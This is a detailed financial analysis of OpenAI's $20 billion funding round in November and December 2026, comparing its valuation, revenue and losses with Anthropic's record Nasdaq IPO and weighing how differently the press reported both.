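OpenAI turned to individuals for the other $9 billion after large institutions had cut their commitments, so individuals had reason to ask why the institutions had not taken it themselves. That doesn't make the shares a bad investment, and broadening the shareholder base before an IPO is a respectable aim. On 8 November EconoTimes reported that Friar had said the round was still open.

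### How the press described the closing

EconoTimes wrote in its headline that the valuation was "nearly 50% above March", while the Milwaukee Sun wrote that it "falls below target". Both can be accurate, because EconoTimes compared it with March's price and the Sun compared it with the $1.5 trillion target that Friar disputes. The Sun's wording is easier to misunderstand, because "falls" suggests a down round, in which a company sells shares for less than last time, although the valuation was much higher than in March.

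Ehsan wrote that OpenAI had got its money "but not on the terms it wanted", and stressed that only 37% of the original $30 billion had arrived. Deutscher described a round that could nearly double in size and make it easier to pay for infrastructure. Her account is more favourable to OpenAI, but it relies on $9 billion that nobody had yet paid. Ehsan compared the round with a target that OpenAI had given up a week earlier, though that target is still the better measure of what the company had set out to do.

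Much of the coverage also took its explanation from one line in Reuters, which said that sentiment towards AI companies had cooled in the past month. Reuters cited the lower valuations that some investors now put on Anthropic, but it did not quote any OpenAI investor who gave cooler sentiment as a reason for investing less. The Sun repeated the explanation four days later alongside Reuters's figures, without adding evidence for it.

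Share prices don't help to decide between these accounts. Nvidia rose 2.8% and Microsoft fell 1% on 6 November, but news of the funding came out around the close of trading, so the day's moves had other causes, as Ehsan notes of Microsoft.

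## Anthropic's stock market listing in the same month

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, thirteen days after OpenAI received its first $11 billion, and raised more than ten times as much. Its listing is the closest comparison for OpenAI's round, because both companies were selling new shares to pay for compute and had approached many of the same investors.

### Anthropic's price before and after the listing

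Anthropic's expected valuation, the most obvious comparison for OpenAI's, was falling while OpenAI collected its funding. In September investors expected Anthropic to list at roughly $2 trillion. By 6 November some valued the planned IPO at about $1.5 trillion, Reuters reported in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*. Deutscher cites a Wall Street Journal report that several of Anthropic's own investors thought even that was unrealistic, and that one suggested closer to $1 trillion.

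Demand for Anthropic's shares was much stronger than those investors had feared. On 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. A day later, Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion. The change added at least $17 billion to the sale, more than OpenAI raised in its whole round. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares for $12.2 billion.

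The final size of the IPO was $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company, according to Anthropic's closing statement (2026). Anthropic also sold $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price to seven technology companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC.

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed their first day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* that they were 45% above the offer price by 4 December.

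Press reports differ on Anthropic's value at these prices. The Straits Times put the first day's closing value at about $1.75 trillion, while Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) put it a quarter lower. The gap probably comes from different share counts. CNBC calculated that $83 a share meant roughly $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). A fully diluted value includes unissued shares that staff and others have a right to receive. CNBC's figure implies about 18 billion shares, while Bhuiyan's implies about 13.4 billion, which may be only those already issued. Private valuations like OpenAI's are usually fully diluted, so the table uses the larger count.

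| Date | Anthropic's share price | Fully diluted value | OpenAI's discount at $1.25 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83 | $1.50 trillion | 17% |
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | $2.02 trillion | 38% |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.76 trillion | 29% |
| 4 December | About $120 | About $2.17 trillion | About 43% |

The $1.5 trillion valuation probably includes the roughly $118 billion that Anthropic itself received. Without that money, the offer price valued the company at about $1.38 trillion, 43% more than its May round did. OpenAI's price had risen by a similar 47% since March, but far more investors were willing to buy Anthropic at its new price.

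### The third quarter compared

Anthropic's figures come from its prospectus, for which it is legally liable. However, auditors had not yet checked the 2026 accounts, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI's figures come from press reports about documents it gave investors.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue | $10 billion, net | $17.0 billion, gross |
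| Growth from the second quarter | Nearly 50% | 47% |
| Growth in the second quarter | About 18% | 144% |
| Operating result | Loss of $13.5 billion | Loss of $0.57 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | Loss of $10.9 billion | Profit of $2.5 billion |
| Compute and other commitments | $665 billion at the end of March | $895 billion by early November |
| Funds at the end of September | More than $100 billion in cash | $146.6 billion, including a credit line |

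The two companies' revenue figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic reports gross revenue and OpenAI reports net. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). If those partners keep about 16%, Anthropic's net revenue was around $15.6 billion, or 56% more than OpenAI's. On a gross basis, OpenAI's revenue would be about $14 billion, and Anthropic's lead would shrink to 21%.

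The choice of revenue measure also affects whether Anthropic looked cheaper than OpenAI. On the gross measure, Anthropic at its offer price and OpenAI at $1.25 trillion both cost 22 times annualised third-quarter revenue. On the net measure, which counts only the money each company keeps, Anthropic cost 24 times revenue and OpenAI 31 times, so OpenAI's investors paid about 30% more per dollar of revenue. They also had no market on which to sell their shares.

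OpenAI's best argument was its growth, since its sales were accelerating while Anthropic's were slowing. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic had lost about $600 million of revenue growth to price cuts and discounts. But Anthropic added $5.4 billion of quarterly revenue, while OpenAI added $3.3 billion.

The gap in operating results is much wider, and the accounting for partner sales can't explain it, because Anthropic records the partners' cut as an expense. Anthropic's prospectus gives an operating loss of $567 million, though *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) gives $536 million. The costs behind that loss included $5 billion of compute bought at short notice, which cost significantly more than capacity under its long contracts, and a $2 billion non-cash charge for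 matching employees' donations. Anthropic's adjusted profit leaves out both the donation charge and share-based pay, while OpenAI's adjusted loss leaves out share-based pay, with no other exclusions known. Deducting the donation charge from Anthropic's adjusted profit would still leave about $0.5 billion, against OpenAI's loss of $10.9 billion.

The two companies are closer on compute obligations. Anthropic's total of $895 billion is larger, but it was current in November, while OpenAI's $665 billion dates from March and has probably grown. Rijo writes that Anthropic's commitments stretch over two decades. OpenAI's July projection of $856 billion covered only five years, an average of $171 billion a year, though it was a spending plan, not a set of signed contracts. Anthropic has to spend $70 billion in the next 12 months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but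 losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That is just over four times its third-quarter revenue, so Anthropic also needs fast growth to pay for what it has ordered.

### Why reports of Anthropic's losses differ so much

That autumn, readers could have seen Anthropic described as profitable or as having made one of the largest half-year losses in corporate history. Both descriptions have a basis in the prospectus.

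| Period | Net loss | Accounting charge included in it | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $42 billion | About $34 billion | $8.06 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $80.7 billion | $72.4 billion | $0.69 billion |
| First nine months of 2026 | $104 billion | $94 billion | $1.26 billion |

The charge comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion and can exchange the loan for shares worth $1 billion at the time. If the shares triple in value, the company owes the investor shares worth $3 billion and has to record a $2 billion loss, although it has paid out no cash. Anthropic's net loss was large because its valuation had risen so much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the notes were in effect already converted.

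*'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reported the $42 billion figure for 2025, based on Reuters's reading of a draft prospectus. The charge and the operating loss account for all of it. For the first nine months of 2026, they account for all but almost $9 billion, which must come from other items outside day-to-day operations, such as financing costs or tax.

Mowshowitz calls Anthropic profitable because its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash in the first half. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News says profit is "still elusive", which is true of net profit. Mills had warned in October that the operating profit Anthropic reported to investors for the second quarter excluded share-based pay. The prospectus has since shown a profit of $974 million for that quarter even after deducting that pay.

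Operating results are the best basis for comparing the two companies because they exclude the revaluation of the notes. Anthropic's operating loss in 2025 was about $8 billion, close to the $8 billion of cash that OpenAI burned that year. Using Anthropic's $42 billion net loss instead would make it look five times worse than OpenAI. The two companies' results diverged in 2026.

### Whether Anthropic took money from OpenAI

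OpenAI behaved as if the listing was a threat. On 20 October, 金融界's *OpenAI加速融资300亿美元，力争抢在Anthropic IPO前锁定资金* (2026) summarised a Reuters report that OpenAI was raising money unusually fast to secure commitments before Anthropic's IPO. The previous week, OpenAI had met sovereign wealth funds and funds that hold shares for the long term, while Anthropic held an investor day. Investors had days or weeks to assess two complicated businesses and divide their money between them. OpenAI also wanted to avoid direct comparison with Anthropic's disclosures, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rushes To Close $30 Billion Funding Round Ahead Of Anthropic's IPO*.

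Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, four days before OpenAI's deadline, so investors could read Anthropic's first-half results before they committed. Its third-quarter results came out on 2 November, after the deadline but before investors transferred the money.

There is less direct testimony. The Financial Times reported that the sale made commitments harder to secure, but it relied on unnamed sources. No named investor appears to have said that they bought less of OpenAI to buy Anthropic.

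There are good reasons why an investor might have preferred Anthropic's shares. Someone who bought them in the IPO could generally sell them the next day, whereas a buyer of OpenAI's might have to wait until well into 2027. Anthropic's prospectus was also public and disclosed unflattering facts, such as that 5% to 7% of this year's revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies. OpenAI's investors had to rely on what the company chose to show them.

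Many funds also limit how much they hold in one sector. For example, a fund that caps its holdings in AI developers at $6 billion and sets aside $5 billion for Anthropic can buy at most $1 billion of OpenAI, however much cash it has. If Anthropic's shares then rise 45%, the fund's Anthropic stake is worth $7.25 billion, which exceeds the cap, so the fund cannot buy any OpenAI shares.

Anthropic's share sales could plausibly have drawn money away from OpenAI. OpenAI fell $19 billion short of its original target, and that shortfall is only 16% of the $119.5 billion that investors paid in Anthropic's two share sales. Only about $2 billion of that money went to existing shareholders, who might have reinvested it in OpenAI. However, much of the IPO money could never have gone to OpenAI, because ordinary savers and funds that buy only listed shares can't take part in a private round.

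Microsoft and Nvidia are a more telling case because both bought OpenAI shares in March and Anthropic shares in November, and neither is among the confirmed buyers in OpenAI's November round. The seven companies in Anthropic's private sale invested $26 billion, more than twice the $11 billion OpenAI had raised. Like OpenAI's suppliers in March, they may have bought shares partly to support a customer, so it is hard to know whether any of that money would otherwise have gone to OpenAI.

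These figures are also evidence that investors still had money for AI. Weeks after OpenAI missed its target, they paid almost $120 billion for Anthropic's shares and pushed up the price on the first day. Competition probably cost OpenAI some money, but mainly because investors with a choice preferred Anthropic's shares on the terms offered. Without the listing, some of them might have settled for OpenAI, while others would still have objected to its price and losses.

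### Whether the listing could help OpenAI

A successful listing can also raise what investors will pay for a rival. Forlini writes that Anthropic's gain "could bode well for OpenAI" if OpenAI puts its affairs in order and times its IPO well. On 4 December, Anthropic was trading at about 35 times annualised net revenue. At the same multiple, OpenAI would be worth $1.4 trillion, the valuation it had sought in September. Anyone still able to buy at $1.25 trillion would then get a discount. The calculation ignores OpenAI's much larger losses, which would justify a lower multiple.

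This help came too late for the first $11 billion, which investors had committed while expectations for Anthropic's listing were falling. If OpenAI had waited until December, it could have pointed to Anthropic's price of more than $2 trillion. But it couldn't have known that, and if the IPO had gone badly, waiting would have weakened its position.

The benefit was still not obvious by early December. OpenAI had extended its $20 billion round, which was still open on 2 December, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026). One possible reason is that Anthropic's share price only partly reflects confidence in AI. It may also reflect investors' expectation that Anthropic will win business customers from OpenAI, which would be a reason to pay less for OpenAI.

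## 7 November to early December 2026: raising the rest

After the first closing, OpenAI still needed $9 billion to reach its $20 billion target. By 6 December it had not announced a final closing, and press reports put the total at either $11 billion or $15 billion. Meanwhile, investors had learned that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing at the end of September.

### How much OpenAI had raised

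On the morning of 12 November, two accounts on X, the market news feed Wall St. Engine and the prediction market Kalshi, posted that OpenAI had raised $15 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation. Wall St. Engine credited CNBC. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reproduces both posts. "Raised" could mean that OpenAI had received the extra $4 billion or that investors had only promised it, and neither post makes clear which.

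Almost three weeks later, the Financial Times gave the lower figure. Its sources said OpenAI had secured about $11 billion in the first closing, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*. On 5 December, 虎嗅网 also reported $11 billion, but as the total on 6 November.

The two figures are compatible if investors paid $11 billion at the first closing and promised another $4 billion in the following week. This is the most likely explanation, because a second payment would have brought OpenAI to three quarters of its target, and the Financial Times's six sources would probably have mentioned it. But some of the promises may have fallen through, as others did in October. Only the $11 billion is reasonably certain, and it is unclear whether OpenAI had $9 billion or $5 billion left to raise.

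OpenAI's reported balance is too uncertain to show whether the company received an extra $4 billion. A source familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet, compared with the "more than $100 billion" in cash reported for the end of September. OpenAI had probably burned about as much cash in two months as the first closing brought in. The increase must therefore have come from elsewhere, perhaps from SoftBank's October instalment or payments by Nvidia, or the $130 billion may include assets other than cash.

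### The extended deadline

Around 1 December, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was struggling to fill the round and had given investors more time to commit. The accounts of its article give no new closing date. Reuters repeated the story but could not immediately verify it, according to Techkoll's *Open AI har svårt att stänga runda på 20 miljarder dollar* (2026), a Swedish summary written by an AI and reviewed by an editor. Techkoll adds that OpenAI was exploring loans and new channels for private share sales.

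The investors expected to take part were MGX, Coatue, Founders Fund, SoftBank, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz. All six names were already public on 6 November, so OpenAI had either found no large new investor since then or had kept any new one out of the press.

OpenAI was also struggling to attract the wealthy individuals it had hoped would supply much of the remaining money. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy client had shown interest, and described "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. In *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, Kitson (2026) attributes this to "certain advisers" and calls the lack of interest unprecedented, but the other accounts mention only one adviser. One firm's clients are a small sample. Still, individuals had put more than $3 billion into the March round, and OpenAI needed them more this time.

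Some backers were annoyed by how OpenAI ran the sale. According to Kitson, OpenAI had presented the fall in valuation as a benefit. A lower price does benefit new buyers, but many of the people OpenAI approached already owned shares, and their paper gains shrank. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* that investors also complained they couldn't see enough of the company's finances. He quotes an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic who called OpenAI "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO", and another who said that the "air has come out of the bubble".

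Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment towards AI improved. Kitson attributes the warning to analysts and says it was about the price of the current round, but Faisal and 虎嗅网 say it was about the listing, which is probably right. A lower listing price would be worse for investors who had already paid. If OpenAI completed the $20 billion round and then listed at $1 trillion, before counting new money from the IPO, November's buyers would be down about 21%.

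In its reply to the Financial Times, OpenAI pointed to its growth in the third quarter, which had ended two months earlier. Annualised revenue had risen by more than 70%, and the enterprise portion had doubled. (Kitson writes that the number of business customers doubled, which is probably a misreading.) OpenAI also had 1.2 billion weekly users, nearly 100 million of them paying, and had told investors to expect revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027.

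The Financial Times was less gloomy in its own commentary, judging it "too soon to say OpenAI has missed its window" to lead the industry (quoted in The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface*, 2026).

### Flat revenue and a missed forecast

Later that week the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier. One of the newspaper's sources said this was about 20% below what the company had expected. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) says that customers had not increased their spending.

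The size of the miss implies a forecast of about $62 billion for the end of November. This fits October press reports that OpenAI expected annualised revenue of at least $70 billion by the end of the year, according to 虎嗅网. Revenue growing at a steady rate from $50 billion to $70 billion over three months would reach $62.6 billion after two. This $70 billion forecast for December is separate from the $70 billion gross figure for September that caused the October dispute.

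| Date | Annualised revenue OpenAI expected | Actual | $1.25 trillion as a multiple of expected revenue | As a multiple of actual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of September | – | About $50 billion | – | 25 |
| End of November | About $62 billion | About $50 billion | 20 | 25 |
| End of December | $70 billion | Not yet known | 18 | – |

An investor who paid 25 times revenue in early November could have expected sales growth to lower the multiple to 18 by the new year. Without that growth, the price looks much higher relative to revenue.

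The stall barely affects OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2026. The company took in about $22.4 billion in the first nine months, and a fourth quarter at a constant annual rate of $50 billion would add $12.5 billion, for a total of $34.9 billion. OpenAI had told investors to expect $35 billion, so the internal forecast it missed must have been higher, at least for this year.

The forecast for 2027 is much harder to defend. If OpenAI starts the year with annualised revenue of $70 billion, it would need to grow by about 6% a month to take in $105 billion that year. If it starts at $50 billion, it would need to grow by about 11% a month, reaching annualised revenue of roughly $175 billion by December 2027. OpenAI grew faster than that in the third quarter of 2026, at 19% a month or slightly more, but only for three months.

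September's figure was "almost" $50 billion and November's was "roughly" $50 billion, so revenue described as flat could have risen or fallen by a few percent. It is also unclear how OpenAI calculates these figures. Landymore writes that it adds income from active subscriptions to a projection of customers' yearly usage based on recent data, but OpenAI declined to explain its method to Forlini. If the projection uses a month in which a popular new model came out, it will extend the launch's surge in usage to the whole year. September was such a month, so its $50 billion figure may be too high.

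### Whether GPT-6.2 was to blame

The Journal's sources blamed the stall on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released on 17 November in two versions, Astra and Sol. In their summaries of the article, Forlini calls the model "at least partially to blame", while Landymore attributes the stall largely to it.

虎嗅网 reports that the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer, who said he had never given a model a bad review, found GPT-6.2 almost unusable for really complex tasks. The developer Theo Browne published a letter telling OpenAI why he hated Astra, though he praised its ability to operate a computer. Sam Altman said on launch day that the models were very smart but that OpenAI had a lot of work to do to make them easier to use and work with.

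Sales data also provide some evidence. On OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to many companies' models, GPT-6.2 Astra accounted for an estimated 5.9% of spending in the week to 3 December. GPT-6 Astra had reached 23.9% the same number of days after its launch in September. But OpenRouter's figures don't cover ChatGPT subscriptions or the contracts that large companies sign directly with OpenAI. The 5.9% also leaves out Sol, the other version, which some customers may have chosen instead.

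The main problem with this explanation is that GPT-6.2 was on sale for only the last 14 of the 61 days in which revenue didn't grow, so it can't have caused a weak October. GPT-6.2 could explain why OpenAI missed its forecast by so much, if the company had expected sales to rise again as they did after GPT-6, but something else must have held revenue back before the launch.

Competition is a better explanation for those first weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 19 days after GPT-6 Astra, and in its fourth week Opus 5.5 took 33.4% of spending on OpenRouter, more than GPT-6 Astra's highest share. Google followed on 13 October with Gemini 4 Argon, at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in October, so customers hadn't stopped spending on AI.

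OpenAI's safety decisions probably contributed too. After it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September, it had no new top model to sell until mid-November. On 30 November the company wrote that it had paused training and evaluation of its strongest models in September to do safety research, and that this had hurt its competitive position. This explanation serves OpenAI's interests because it makes a commercial setback look like a responsible choice, but the cancelled launch supports it.

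### Advertising, cybersecurity and 100 million subscribers

OpenAI did not dispute the $50 billion in its published replies. It told Forlini that it was "rapidly growing" into an "increasingly diversified business", that advertising was "scaling rapidly" and that enterprise revenue had doubled in the third quarter. A spokesman told the Journal that the company was finding significant new business in areas such as cybersecurity, where it sells products under its Daybreak programme. He also said the technology's economic potential was still at a very early stage.

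Advertising is the only new business for which OpenAI gave numbers. Sarah Friar said at an Axios event on 3 December that annualised advertising revenue had grown from $2 billion to $3 billion in less than a month. According to 虎嗅网, the higher figure annualises sales from Cyber Monday alone, one of the biggest online shopping days of the year in the US. OpenAI would have taken about $8 million that day, more than it can expect on an ordinary day in February. Even at $3 billion, advertising would be only 6% of revenue. It may well become a large business, given how many people use ChatGPT without paying, but in November it was too small to make up for weak sales elsewhere.

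On 2 December OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying users. Very few internet companies have that many, and consumers had clearly not abandoned the product. If consumers still provide half of OpenAI's revenue, each paying user brings in about $250 a year including advertising, or $21 a month, which is close to the $20 price of ChatGPT Plus. To close the $12 billion gap between actual and expected revenue, OpenAI would need 50 million more subscribers paying $20 a month.

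虎嗅网 points out another limit. A subscriber who uses ChatGPT twice as much still pays $20 but costs more to serve. A business that pays by usage pays more as it uses more AI, which helps explain why Anthropic earns more with far fewer customers. Greg Brockman seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. In a memo to staff that the press reported on 4 December, he said that user numbers would no longer be OpenAI's most important measure before the IPO, and that staff should instead prioritise work that brings in revenue soon.

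OpenAI was also opening new sales channels. It put ChatGPT Enterprise on Amazon's cloud marketplace on 9 November. On 1 December, it and Amazon agreed to send joint teams of engineers to help customers install AI systems, and the next day Salesforce said it would offer OpenAI's products to all its developers and office staff. These deals came too late to add much to November's revenue, but they are a more concrete reason to expect growth than the third-quarter figures OpenAI kept repeating.

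### The market on 4 December

AI shares fell on Friday 4 December, after the Journal's report. CoreWeave lost 12% and Nvidia 8%, according to Forlini, while Anthropic was roughly flat. Reuters reported the same day that the cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default and the yields on several of its dollar bonds had reached record highs, as investors worried about OpenAI's finances.

Nvidia's fall is weak evidence of concern about OpenAI, because Jensen Huang had faced a difficult Senate hearing the day before. The falls in CoreWeave and Oracle shares are stronger evidence, since both companies build data centre capacity that OpenAI has promised to pay for. In October, investors had sold the same companies' shares over a change in how OpenAI measured its revenue. This time they had better reason to sell, because the revenue itself had fallen short.

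The reaction could hurt OpenAI if it raises Oracle's borrowing costs. Oracle would then find it harder to finance further construction for OpenAI, which might have to pay for more of its compute up front. Anthropic's steady price suggests that investors didn't read the report as bad news for every AI developer.

### The choice for investors who had not yet paid

The investors who paid on 6 November bought their shares at a fixed price and can't return them. OpenAI gave everyone else a free option by extending the deadline, meaning they could buy later at a set price but didn't have to.

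Suppose two investors each plan to buy $100 million of shares at $1.25 trillion, but only the first pays in November. If good news makes OpenAI worth $1.4 trillion, the second can still buy before the deadline, and both gain $12 million. If bad news cuts its worth to $1.1 trillion, the first loses $12 million and the second can decline to buy. The round was short of buyers, so investors had little reason to fear that the shares would sell out while they waited.

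An undecided investor could also ask for better terms. Cutting the valuation would upset those who had already paid. If OpenAI sold the rest of the round at a $1.1 trillion valuation and fully compensated the first buyers, it would owe them about $1.5 billion in extra shares. It could more easily offer new investors protection against a low listing price, though the first group would probably want the same.

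Or they could buy Anthropic's shares on the stock exchange, an alternative that had not existed when the talks began in September.

Existing shareholders had less freedom, because a failed round could also reduce the paper value of the shares they already owned. That could explain why they were the ones under pressure.

OpenAI had enough cash to refuse a bad offer. It could close the round at $11 billion or $15 billion and wait for the IPO, which the Financial Times's sources now expected in the first half of 2027. Kitson presents that date as a result of Anthropic's listing, but Altman had ruled out 2026 two months before Anthropic listed. The narrower window is mildly good news for buyers, who might wait seven months for a public market instead of thirteen. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) calls the new date a delay, which is true only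 relative to the original plan to list in 2026.
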